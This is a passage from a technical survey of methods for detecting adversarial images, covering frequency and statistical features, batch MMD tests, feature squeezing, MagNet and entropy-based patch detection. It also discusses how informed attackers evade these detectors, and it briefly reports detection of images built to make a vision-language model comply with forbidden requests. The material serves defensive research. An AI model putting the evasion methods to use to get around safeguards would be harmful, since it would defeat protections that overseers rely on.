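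In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) tested how well the Fourier magnitudes alone distinguish attacked images from clean ones. They attacked a standard image classifier, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, and kept about 8,000 pairs of images in which it labelled the clean image correctly and the attacked version wrongly. For each image they computed all 3,072 magnitudes, 32 × 32 for each colour channel. They then trained a separate logistic regression for each attack, which classifies an image as clean or attacked using a weighted sum of its magnitudes.

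They measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it does not give the detection rate at the threshold a defender would use.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AUC of the Fourier detector |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% |
| BIM (PGD without the random start) | 97.8% |
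| PGD | 97.9% |
| DeepFool | 60.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 56.1% |

The gap between the top three rows and the bottom two comes from the size of the perturbations. Harder and colleagues gave FGSM, BIM and PGD an L∞ limit of 0.03, about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest point where the label changes and stops as soon as it does, and the Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for the smallest change that works, so both leave the detector much less to measure. Training on one of these two attacks did not help with the other: a detector trained on Carlini-Wagner images reached an AUC of only 59.3% on DeepFool. Among the larger attacks, a detector trained on FGSM reached 97.5% on PGD.

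Harder and colleagues had to apply the Fourier transform to the network's activations to catch the two weaker signals. This raised the AUC for Carlini-Wagner images to 93.3%, but it requires access to the network, so the method no longer analyses the input alone. Phase measured on the input image was useless, with results between 50.5% and 52.8% across the five attacks.

Harder and colleagues also tested one quarter of the coefficients at a time. For BIM, the lowest-numbered quarter gave an AUC of 53.8% and the highest-numbered 59.0%, while the two in between gave 98.0% and 98.5%. They concluded that attacks mostly affect the middle frequencies. This is doubtful, because the coefficients in their formula mirror each other, as in the eight-pixel row. In a 32-pixel image, the finest wave is therefore number 16, and number 31 is a slow wave again. If the quarters follow this numbering, the two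 middle ones hold the finest detail, and Harder and colleagues actually found the trace at high frequencies. The four results are nearly symmetric, which fits this explanation.

### Directions in which clean images barely vary

Five years earlier, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, had looked for the same kind of trace without assuming that it consists of waves. Their detector, mentioned in the previous section, uses principal components, the ranked directions in which clean images vary. For each direction j, it computes

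zⱼ = (uⱼ · x) / √λⱼ,

where x is the image after subtracting the average training image, uⱼ is the direction and λⱼ is the variance of clean images along it. Dividing by √λⱼ puts all the directions on the same scale. If clean images typically vary by 0.001 in some direction, a perturbation that adds 0.01 there moves z by 10. The same 0.01 in a direction where images vary by 5 would disappear.

The detector's score is the variance of the z values over the lowest-ranked directions. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the directions from the 2,500th onwards, out of 3,072. The AUC for detecting FGSM was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs. For an attack that took many small steps, it was 100%, 92.8% and 92.4% respectively.

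They also tried to defeat their own detector by changing the many-step attack so that the score had to stay within one standard deviation of the clean average. On MNIST the modified attack never succeeded, and on CIFAR-10 it failed for 92% of the images. However, an attacker who can choose which image to use needs only one of the remaining 8%. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that "any narrow metric can be gamed" and suggested combining several detectors, so that an attacker would have to make a more conspicuous change to evade them all.

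Carlini and Wagner later concluded that the signal was specific to MNIST. A likely reason is that the border of an MNIST image is black in almost every example, whereas photographs have no such uniform region. Directions made up of border pixels therefore have almost no variance among clean digits, and any attack that changes the border pixels produces an enormous score. Hendrycks and Gimpel's figures are consistent with this explanation, since every FGSM image on MNIST lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

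### Gradients, edges and texture

In image processing, the gradient at a pixel is the rate at which brightness changes around it. This is a different quantity from the loss gradient that an attacker follows. The Sobel filter, a common way to compute the image gradient, compares the pixels on the left with those on the right to get a horizontal change gₓ, and those above with those below to get a vertical change gᵧ. The gradient's strength is √(gₓ² + gᵧ²), and the ratio of the two changes gives its direction.

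A gradient histogram counts how many pixels have gradients in each range of directions. In a photograph of a picket fence, most of the strong gradients are horizontal, so a few bins hold most of the count. A perturbation adds weak gradients in many directions, especially in flat areas such as the sky, and fills the other bins. Entropy summarises how even the counts are:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of the count in bin j. If one of 36 bins holds everything, H is 0. If all 36 hold equal shares, H is about 5.2. A clean photograph of grass may already be close to the upper end, so a perturbation has little room to raise it.

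The Sobel filter misses the alternating perturbation because it compares a pixel's left neighbour with its right neighbour and skips the pixel itself. In the clean eight-pixel row, each such comparison gives 2. It still gives 2 after the perturbation, because both neighbours have moved by the same amount, even though the sum of squared differences rose from 7 to 111. The filter does detect a perturbation that alternates in pairs (+2, +2, −2, −2), which changes the comparisons to −2 or 6. The defender therefore has a reason to use several measurements, even if they seem to measure much the same thing.

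Edge density is the share of pixels that an edge detector marks as part of an outline. A perturbation can break up a clean outline or create short false ones. Texture response is the average output of a set of Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular width and direction. Both measures reduce the image to one number, so they are poor at detecting small altered areas. If a patch covers 2% of an image and doubles the edge density there, the average for the whole image rises by only about 2%. Defences against patches therefore compute their measures region by region.

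### Natural scene statistics and noise residuals

Bright and dark photographs have very different pixel values, which makes raw values hard to compare. Natural scene statistics get round this by measuring each pixel against its surroundings:

v(n) = (x(n) − μ(n)) / (σ(n) + 1),

where μ(n) is the average brightness of a small window around pixel n and σ(n) is the standard deviation within that window. The 1 prevents division by zero in perfectly flat areas. Across ordinary photographs, the histogram of these values tends to have a similar bell-like shape, with a sharp peak at zero. The screen fits a curve to the histogram and checks whether its width and shape are within the usual range.

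With a window of three pixels, v is 0 for each of the six inner pixels in the clean row, because each equals the average of its window. After the alternating perturbation, the values switch between −0.87 and +0.87. Adding 2 to every pixel in the clean row instead leaves v at 0, because each pixel and its window's average rise by the same amount.

Steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in image files, offers another set of measurements. Someone hiding a message may change many pixels by a tiny amount, much as an attacker does. Harder and colleagues mention a detector by Liu and colleagues that borrows from this field and estimates how probable it is that an attack has modified the pixels. The usual starting point in steganalysis is the noise residual, the part of a pixel that its neighbours do not predict. In its simplest form,

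r(n) = x(n) − [x(n − 1) + x(n + 1)] / 2.

All six residuals in the clean row are 0. With the alternating perturbation, they alternate between −4 and +4. Subtracting the prediction removes most of the picture and keeps the noise, so a perturbation that is tiny compared with the picture can be large compared with the residuals. The detector counts how often particular combinations of residuals occur side by side. In smooth regions of a clean photograph, large residuals of opposite sign rarely follow each other.

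Camera noise, sharpening and file compression also change the residuals, so a threshold set on images from one camera may not work for images from another. Residuals are less effective at detecting attacks that change only a few pixels, because nearly all the combinations stay the same.

### Comparing a whole batch with clean data

The measurements so far score one image at a time. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, instead tested whether a batch of inputs comes from the same distribution as the clean data. They argued that adversarial inputs must come from a different distribution, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This doesn't quite follow, since classifiers also make mistakes on clean inputs. But if the two distributions do differ, a suitable test will detect the difference given enough inputs.

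Grosse and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel k(a, b), a function that gives two inputs a similarity score. A Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With P as the clean distribution and Q as the distribution of incoming inputs,

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x₁, x₂)] + E[k(y₁, y₂)] − 2E[k(x₁, y₁)].

The x's are clean inputs drawn at random from P, the y's are inputs drawn from Q, and E is the average over these draws. The formula compares similarity within each group with similarity between the groups. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two clean images and also 0.6 between two incoming images. If the average similarity between a clean image and an incoming one is 0.6 too, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. If that between-group average is 0.5, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2.

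For a single incoming image, the middle term has no meaning because there is no second y to compare it with. The only remaining measure is how much the image resembles the clean ones, and a harmless photograph of something unusual also scores low on that. A batch helps because averaging cancels out the differences between individual images. Suppose clean images score 10 on some measure with a standard deviation of 4, and an attack adds 2. A single attacked image that scores 12 is within the normal range. But the average of 100 clean images has a standard deviation of only 0.4, so a batch average of 12 is five standard deviations above the clean mean.

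The defender still needs a threshold. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, a permutation test. The defender pools the clean and incoming inputs, splits them into two groups at random and computes the MMD between the groups. She repeats this many times to learn how large the MMD gets by chance. For a false alarm rate of 5%, she sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the random splits exceed.

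Grosse and colleagues ran their test on MNIST, on Android malware and on medical data. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if the test flagged all 200 random batches of that size. Fifty adversarial inputs were enough for most combinations of dataset and attack. Detecting an attack that changed about 20 pixels per MNIST image required 100. Another attack, designed for decision trees, changed one pixel on average, and the test missed it even with 500 images.

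The distances they measured on MNIST help to explain these results:

| What they did to the images | MMD from the training images |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.105 |
| Attack that changes about 1 pixel | 0.100 |
| Attack that changes about 20 pixels | 0.140 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 |
| Blurring | 1.021 |

Mirroring the digits moved them further from the training images than the weaker FGSM attack did, and blurring moved them further than any of the attacks. MMD detects that a batch differs from the training images, whatever the cause, so dirt on a camera lens could trigger the same detection as an attack.

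Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attack. On CIFAR-10, the test failed to detect it even with all 10,000 test images in the batch. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attacks of this type defeat their approach. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) blamed the test's failures on how earlier researchers had set it up. They replaced the Gaussian kernel with one based on a deep network, tuned the test to detect as many differences as possible, and accounted for the possibility that adversarial inputs might not be independent of each other. With these changes, the test could distinguish adversarial data from clean data.

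Small batches remained a problem. Zhou and colleagues applied MMD to a classifier's activations and detected 91% of attacked batches of 100 images, 78% of those of 50 and 59% of those of 20. They attribute the decline to MMD reacting mainly to a shift in the average, whereas attacked images often differ more in their spread. Their own test also measures that spread and how the activations respond to added noise. Against attacks with an ε of 4/255, it detected nearly every batch of 10 images.

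Even a perfect batch test would not identify which inputs are adversarial. A service could use one to detect an attack and switch on slower checks, but a self-driving car approaching a stop sign has to determine whether that particular image is adversarial.

### FeatureLens: 51 measurements and a small classifier

FeatureLens, which Yang and colleagues released in December 2025, puts many of these measurements together for single images:

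| Group | Number of features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 9 | Energy shares of the low, middle and high bands; energy concentration and average magnitude in the high band; entropy, skewness, kurtosis and contrast of the spectrum |
| Gradient | 39 | Mean, standard deviation and entropy of the gradients; a histogram of directions with 36 bins |
| Edge and texture | 2 | Edge density; average response of the Gabor filters |
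| Distributional shift | 1 | An MMD score against a set of clean images |

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of it lies in extreme values. The last feature applies MMD to a single image, so it can only measure how much that image differs from the clean reference images.

Yang and colleagues rescaled each feature using its mean and standard deviation and passed all 51 to a small classifier. They tried a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between normal and adversarial images; a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units; and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees. For each attack they used 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 normal images, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, an existing collection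 of adversarial images based on ImageNet photographs.

On known attacks, meaning those it had trained on, FeatureLens classified between 97.8% and 99.75% of the images correctly, according to the paper's abstract. One result in the full table is slightly higher, at 99.85%. When the test attack differed from the training attack, the reported range was 86.17% to 99.6%. The classifiers behaved quite differently:

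| Classifier | Accuracy on known attacks | Average accuracy across attacks | Trained on Carlini-Wagner, tested on DAmageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.80–98.40% | 96.9% | 88.79% |
| Neural network | 99.40–99.62% | 94.2% | 86.17% |
| XGBoost | 99.50–99.85% | 95.2% | 89.84% |

The third column averages the means that Yang and colleagues list for each training attack. These means include a mixed test set that contains the training attack, so they are probably a little too high. XGBoost has the highest AUC, and Yang and colleagues call it the best overall, but the SVM has the best average accuracy across attacks, despite being the weakest on attacks it was trained on. The other two classifiers may have learned details of the training attack that do not carry over to other attacks.

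In the neural network's worst case, accuracy fell to 86.17% while the AUC stayed at 99.19%. Nearly every adversarial image still scored higher than nearly every clean one, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A defender with some examples of the new attack could probably recover most of the lost accuracy by moving the threshold, but she has no such examples if the attack is unknown.

Accuracy on a test set that is half adversarial also doesn't show how many false alarms there would be when attacks are rare. The service described earlier receives 100 attacks among 100,000 images a day, so wrongly flagging 0.25% of clean images would mean about 250 false alarms a day.

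The result for Carlini-Wagner images is the most surprising. FeatureLens classified at least 98.4% of them correctly, whereas Harder and colleagues' Fourier detector was barely better than guessing. The additional features may explain part of the gap, and so may differences in the photographs and the attack settings, since a high κ produces larger perturbations. The clean and attacked images may also have differed in some way unrelated to the attack. If an experimenter resizes or compresses only one group, for example, frequency and gradient features will easily detect the difference. Running clean images through every step of the attack except the perturbation would test this, but Yang and colleagues' experimental section describes no such control. They also write that they kept DAmageNet for testing only, yet their results include detectors trained on it, so it is unclear how they divided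 the data.

In their analysis of XGBoost, the share of energy in the middle frequencies, the entropy of the spectrum and one bin of the gradient histogram are among the most important features. Dropping the 14 least useful features reduced performance by about 5%.

FeatureLens was also tested on images that make a vision-language model, a chatbot that accepts pictures, comply with forbidden requests. Each test used 500 clean images and 500 altered ones. Accuracy was 98.20% when the attacker could change the pixels without limit, 94.83% with a limit of 64/255, 92.41% with 32/255 and 86.82% with 16/255. The smallest limit is twice the one Harder and colleagues used for PGD. Accuracy would probably fall further at smaller limits, if the attack still works with such small changes.

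### Does the separability theorem guarantee detection?

Yang and colleagues back up their experiments with two theorems. Theorem 1 concerns a clean image x, its adversarial version x′ and their feature lists φ(x) and φ(x′):

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² ≥ δ₁² + δ₂².

Here δ₁ is the change in high-frequency energy and δ₂ is the change in gradient entropy. The theorem holds for any two images, because the squared distance over all the features is at least as large as the part from these two. It does not show that either change is greater than zero. For example, adding 2 to every pixel changes neither feature, as long as no pixel hits the top of the scale, so the theorem guarantees only that the distance is at least zero.

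Theorem 2 assumes that the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) exceeds the normal variation within a class. It concludes that a linear classifier can separate the two images. The proof constructs one:

w = φ(x′) − φ(x),  b = −w · φ(x) − ½‖w‖².

The classifier computes w · φ + b and checks the sign. The result is −½‖w‖² for the clean image and +½‖w‖² for the adversarial one, so the dividing plane lies halfway between the two images' values of φ. Such a plane exists for any two distinct points, so the proof works without the assumption about normal variation.

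A real detector needs one rule that works for all images, and it never sees the clean version of an attacked image. Suppose there is only one feature, with values of 10 and 12 for clean images A and B, and an attack moves A up to 15 and B down to 7. Each image moves by 5, well over the difference of 2 between the clean images, so the theorem's assumption holds. A threshold of 12.5 separates A from its adversarial version, and a threshold of 9.5 does the same for B. No single threshold works for both, because the clean values lie between the adversarial values. For one linear rule to work, attacks would also have to move different images in roughly the same direction. FGSM and PGD may well do this, but only experiments can show it.

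The attacks in the main experiments target a classifier or a chatbot, and none tries to keep the 51 features normal. An attacker who knew about the detector would add its score to her loss function, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did with their single feature. She could follow the gradients of most of the frequency and texture features directly, since these change smoothly with the pixels. The output of XGBoost's decision trees changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient, but she could train a small neural network on the same features and attack that instead. Keeping 51 features normal should be harder than keeping one normal, but the published accuracy figures don't measure how much harder.

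## Comparing the model's answers before and after simplifying the input

Most of the measurements in the previous section don't use the model, so they can flag a harmless photograph of gravel and pass an attacked image that looks smooth. Another kind of screen runs the model on both the input and a simplified copy, such as a slightly blurred version, and flags the input if the two answers differ a lot. Slight blurring should barely change the answer for a clean image. An adversarial perturbation depends on many small changes working together, and blurring may disrupt them.

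### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued that images allow far more variation than a classifier needs. An 8-bit greyscale pixel can take 256 values, but people can read a handwritten digit in pure black and white. An attacker can exploit this extra variation. A "squeezer" removes some of it by turning many slightly different images into the same simpler one. Xu, Evans and Qi used three kinds of squeezer.

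Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced values. For pixels between 0 and 1, the formula is

q(x) = round(x · (2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1).

With b = 1, every pixel becomes black or white. A change of 0.3 then has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8, as most pixels in an MNIST image do.

Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. In the row 20, 20, 255, 20, 20, a three-pixel window turns the 255 into 20. This helps against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by too much for rounding to undo.

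Non-local means finds small patches that resemble each other within a wider area and averages them. Noise that differs between the patches tends to cancel out, while an edge that they share remains.

The eight-pixel row from the previous section shows how differently these filters can behave. The attacker again adds +2 and −2 alternately:

| Squeezer | Clean row | Attacked row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, 105, 106, 107 | 102, 99, 104, 101, 106, 103, 108, 105 |
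| 5 bits | 99, 99, 99, 107, 107, 107, 107, 107 | 99, 99, 107, 99, 107, 107, 107, 107 |
| 4 bits | 102 everywhere | 102 everywhere |
| Median of three pixels | 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, 105, 106, 107 | 102, 102, 101, 104, 103, 106, 105, 105 |

For the linear classifier with alternating weights, the median filter reduces the perturbation's effect from 0.16 to −0.02, and rounding to 4 bits reduces it to zero. Rounding to 5 bits leaves the effect at 0.16 because it erases six of the eight changes but enlarges the other two from 2 to 8. However, rounding to 4 bits also erases the gradual brightening that was the row's only content.

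To compare the answers, let f(x) stand for the model's whole list of probabilities and not only its label. The score is

s(x) = max over q of ‖f(x) − f(q(x))‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Suppose a clean image moves from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.86, 0.14) after squeezing. Its score is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. An attacked image moves from (0.15, 0.85) to (0.80, 0.20), which gives 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30. Half the score is the share of probability that moved to other labels, here 4% and 65%. The highest possible score is 2.

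Xu and colleagues took the maximum over several squeezers because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and one squeezer that undoes it is enough. But the maximum also reflects whichever squeezer does the most damage to each clean image. This raises the threshold, which they set so that no more than 5% of clean images exceeded it.

The threshold came to 0.0029 on MNIST and 1.1402 on CIFAR-10. Squeezing therefore hardly changes the model's output for most handwritten digits, but for about one in twenty clean CIFAR-10 photographs it shifts more than half of the probability to other labels. The screen misses any adversarial image for which the shift is smaller than that. Stronger squeezing can make detection worse. Cutting CIFAR-10 images to one bit per colour raised the threshold to 1.9997, and the screen then caught only 1.3% of successful attacks. The best combinations of squeezers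 caught 98% on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10, but these attacks all came from attackers who did not know about the defence. With three squeezers, the model has to run four times per image.

Yun and colleagues learn the filters from clean images rather than choosing them by hand. The part of their detector that compares outputs starts with transformations that change nothing, then adjusts them so that they alter the network's activations but keep its answers stable. This could reduce the damage to clean images, but it requires access to the activations.

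### Screens that rebuild the image

An autoencoder can replace a fixed filter. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained autoencoders to reproduce clean images, expecting them to reproduce attacked ones less faithfully. One of MagNet's detectors measures the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖, where x is the input image and AE(x) is the rebuilt one. This detector doesn't need the classifier, but it tends to miss small perturbations because they barely change the error.

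For those, MagNet compares the classifier's answers to x and AE(x). Meng and Chen found that the difference is hard to detect when the classifier is very confident. Suppose there are two labels, and the top one leads by 20 in raw score for x and by 5 for AE(x). Its probability falls only from almost 100% to 99.3%. Meng and Chen therefore divided the raw scores by a "temperature" before applying softmax. At a temperature of 10, the same leads give probabilities of 88% and 62%, a difference that is easy to detect. On CIFAR-10 they used temperatures of 10 and 40, because the lower one worked better on low-confidence attacks and the higher one on high-confidence attacks.

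Training an autoencoder takes more work than choosing a filter, and it doesn't always catch more attacks. When Xu and colleagues compared MagNet, which uses autoencoders, with feature squeezing at equal false alarm rates, MagNet caught more attacks on MNIST and feature squeezing caught more on CIFAR-10.

Huang and colleagues rebuild the image with a network that encodes it, applies a Fourier transform, passes the real and imaginary parts through separate learned filters, and converts the result back into an image. The screen flags the input if the classifier labels the original and the rebuilt image differently. In a second version, the network first resizes the image slightly at random, a step they call "gradient masking".

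They tested both versions on five attacks: FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and one that changes only a few pixels. The table gives the lowest and highest detection accuracy across these attacks:

| Images | Classifier's accuracy on clean images | Rebuilding only | Rebuilding with random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.14% | 45.7–93.6% | 61.1–88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.42% | 43.9–77.1% | 48.2–71.2% |
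| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 92.68% | 15.7–33.3% | 74.1–82.4% |

The study's tables don't include a false alarm rate, so the SVHN result is hard to judge. Random resizing may have broken the attacks, but it may also have changed the model's labels for many clean house numbers. On CIFAR-10, most results are between 44% and 60%, which is unimpressive.

Comparing only labels also discards useful information. With two possible labels, an image is flagged if simplifying it lowers the probability of its original label from 51% to 49%, because the label changes, but a much larger drop from 99% to 55% goes undetected. Since the labels either match or differ, the defender has no threshold to adjust if there are too many false alarms.

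### Raising an alarm or replacing the input

The same transformation can serve for detection or for repair. To detect, the defender compares the two answers and otherwise keeps the original one. To repair, she discards the original image and uses the model's answer to the simplified copy. Xu and colleagues measured how well each squeezer repairs CIFAR-10 images:

| Squeezer | Attacked images labelled correctly | Clean images labelled correctly |
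|---|---|---|
| None | 2.27% | 94.84% |
| 5 bits | 20.55% | 94.55% |
| 4 bits | 44.82% | 93.11% |
| Non-local means | 53.00% | 91.18% |
| Median, 2 × 2 pixels | 77.27% | 89.29% |

The squeezers that correct the model's answers on more attacked images also cause more errors on clean ones. For a service that receives 100,000 images a day, nearly all of them clean, the median filter would add about 5,500 wrong answers a day, with no indication of which they were. The CIFAR-10 detector would flag about 4,900 clean images a day, but the operator could see which images were flagged and would still have the model's original answers. Detection therefore suits systems that have a safe fallback, such as a drone that can return to base, but an alarm alone is little help to a system that needs an answer immediately.

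Repair can also give an attacker a new opening. Xu and colleagues describe an image in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. It looks plain grey to a person, but the one-bit filter turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. A defender who only repairs inputs would pass that picture to the model. Comparing the model's answers before and after filtering would probably reveal a large difference.

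*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) uses "purifiers", which remove perturbations from voice recordings, both to repair inputs and to detect attacks. For detection, it measures how much purification changes the speaker-recognition score and sets the detection threshold using clean recordings.

In a separate experiment, the attacker knew the purifier and designed recordings to fool the system that used it. The experiment measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. With one of the purifiers in place, these recordings raised the rate to 53.3%, but the unprotected system's rate on the same recordings was only 1.2%. Because the recordings fooled the system only after purification, comparing its scores with and without the purifier should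 have exposed many of them. An attacker would have to fool both versions at once to get past that comparison.

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that MagNet's detectors first reject images with large perturbations, and its autoencoder then corrects the small perturbations that get through. Meng and Chen tested MagNet on Carlini-Wagner images at many confidence levels. As confidence rose, repair worked less well and detection worked better. Overall performance dipped at intermediate levels, where neither was at its best, but MagNet still rejected or correctly labelled more than 80% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images at every level. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

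Those attackers did not know about MagNet. When Meng and Chen let the attacker design inputs against the repairing autoencoder, with the detectors switched off, accuracy fell to about zero. They then trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each test, which raised accuracy to about 81%. The attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight, and accuracy is about 92% the rest of the time, which averages to roughly 81%. The protection therefore depends on the attacker preparing for only one autoencoder. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reports defeating MagNet with only slightly more distortion.

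### When the attack is not the fragile part

All of these screens rely on the assumption that simplification destroys the attack before it destroys the content. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* by sliding a dark square across CIFAR-10 images and averaging the entropy of the model's probabilities over all positions. Entropy is high when the model is unsure. Across nine attacks and more than 1,800 images, attacked images had clearly higher averages than clean ones. As a detector, the method was over 62% accurate in most cases and 96.5% at best. The assumption therefore seems to hold on average, but the two groups can overlap a lot. A clean photograph that is hard to classify will also have high entropy, with or without the square.

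Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give a condition that any change of label must meet:

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂.

Here γ is the top label's lead in raw score over the runner-up, and Δ is the list of changes that the transformation causes in the raw scores. If the lead is 2, the label can change only if ‖Δ‖₂ is at least about 1.41, for example if the top score falls by 1 and the runner-up rises by 1. The condition applies to both clean and attacked images, so a clean image with a small lead can easily change label, while an attacked image with a large lead may keep its label. An attacker can create a large lead deliberately, for instance by setting a high κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

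Kalita and Singh also tested how much the comparison helps beyond using the model's own confidence. They applied six mild changes, including small rotations, blur and JPEG compression, and scored how stable the answers were. Against PGD with a limit of 2/255, stability separated clean from attacked images with an AUC of 83%. Confidence alone reached 37%, which is worse than guessing, because the model was often more confident about the attacked images. But for finding ordinary mistakes on clean images, stability did worse than confidence and took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Some models for retinal scans gave many answers that were stable but wrong.

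Comparing answers before and after simplification misses some attacks. Xu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 detector caught every successful L2 Carlini-Wagner image but only 20.8% of FGSM images and 55% of BIM images. The researchers suspect that their squeezers work well only against small perturbations. Harder and colleagues' Fourier detector was almost perfect on FGSM but little better than guessing on Carlini-Wagner. The models and attack settings differed, but the contrast suggests that each kind of detector could catch attacks the other misses.

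An attacker who knows about the defence can also make her perturbation more likely to survive squeezing. Xu and colleagues tested an attack by He and colleagues that adds the squeezing score to the attacker's loss. It evaded their MNIST detector for 68% of images when the attacker could change pixels without limit, and for 1% when she could change each pixel by at most 0.3. They did not run this test on colour photographs, where the detector's much higher threshold leaves an attacker more room.

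In other cases the content itself is fragile. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a screen that modified images in controlled ways and recorded how several deepfake detectors responded. The combined responses revealed attacks well in the first tests. But saving a genuine photograph as a moderate-quality JPEG produced almost the same pattern as an attack, with a cosine similarity above 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers moved on to another method because a screen that treats ordinary JPEGs as attacks would flag a large share of everyday photographs.

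Content can also be fragile simply because it is small. A crack in a photograph of a weld may be only one pixel wide, and a median filter can remove the crack just as it removes a perturbation. If the filter is part of a detector, the model's answer changes from "cracked" to "sound" and the detector wrongly flags the clean image as adversarial. If the filter is used to repair inputs, the system reports that the cracked weld is sound.

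## Finding adversarial patches and clothing

A filter that simplifies the whole image also changes regions the attacker never touched. A patch alters only one region, so whole-image measurements, such as the energy in each frequency band, dilute its effect. Patch screens therefore measure small regions separately and look for ones that stand out.

Small patches can be effective. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, placed patches covering about 2% of the image near the borders of ImageNet photographs. The patches reduced the accuracy of the Inception v3 image classifier from 75.61% to 11.00%. Rounding the pixels to 3 bits, as in feature squeezing, raised it only to 13.4%.

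Many patches target object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. The attacker often wants a person to go undetected. Researchers measure detectors by average precision (AP), which combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%.

### Entropy in a sliding window

An entropy screen slides a small window across the image and computes the entropy at each position. It uses the same formula as for gradient histograms, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, but pᵢ is now the share of the window's pixels that have brightness i. In a 4-by-4-pixel window of sky, eight pixels might have brightness 100 and eight brightness 101, so H is 1 bit. If all 16 pixels differ in brightness, as they might in a noisy adversarial patch, H is 4 bits, the maximum for 16 pixels.

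Entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are or how much their values differ. A window of black and white squares also scores 1 bit, and smooth shading across pixel values 100 to 115 scores 4 bits. Larger windows reduce the problem with smooth shading, because its values then repeat, but foliage and crowds can still score high.

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, compared pieces of adversarial patches with pieces of ordinary photographs, each 50 by 50 pixels. The mean entropy of the patches was at least about 30% higher, although the two groups overlapped slightly. Their defence, Jedi, first maps the entropy of the image and keeps the windows above

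threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images. The defender sets w₁ by how cautious she wants to be, and w₂ depends on the entropy of the current image, because a threshold that suits an empty corridor may not suit a busy street. If μ is 5 bits, σ is 0.8 and the weights add up to 1, Jedi keeps windows with entropy above 5.8 bits.

The kept windows rarely match the patch exactly. Jedi discards scattered ones, which usually come from natural edges, and a small autoencoder completes the rest into a full patch shape. Tarchoun and colleagues trained the autoencoder on simulated patch positions and shapes, so Jedi is partly learning-based. Finally, Jedi inpaints the marked area, filling it from the boundary inwards with values from the surrounding pixels.

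*SpaNN* (2025) describes a version of Jedi that also flags an image if the classifier's label changes after inpainting.

Tarchoun and colleagues counted a patch as located if the overlap between the marked area and the true patch was more than half of their combined area. They compared Jedi with local gradient smoothing, the method that Naseer and colleagues had proposed:

| Images and type of patch | Located by Jedi | Located by gradient smoothing |
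|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, noise-like | 87.20% | 44.50% |
| Pascal VOC 07, noise-like | 90.71% | 34.30% |
| CASIA (people indoors), printable | 93.49% | 57.25% |
| INRIA (people outdoors), natural-looking | 38.80% | 73.11% |

The 90% average detection rate claimed for Jedi in the abstract matches the first three rows, but including the fourth would lower it to about 78%. On ImageNet, Jedi raised accuracy under attack from 39.26% to 64.34%, compared with 74.10% on clean images. On INRIA, where the backgrounds are busier, it raised AP under attack by printable patches from 12.17% to 28.03%, still far below the 53.22% on clean images.

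Tarchoun and colleagues also tested Jedi against an informed attacker by creating patches with limited entropy. These partly evaded Jedi, but their success rate fell from 64% to 8%, leaving them of little use to an attacker. The researchers suggest that patches may inherently need high entropy because they have to fit so much information into a small area, though they say this still needs a theoretical proof. A better search might find patches that theirs missed, and a larger pattern might need less variation in each window.

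### Smoothing strong gradients

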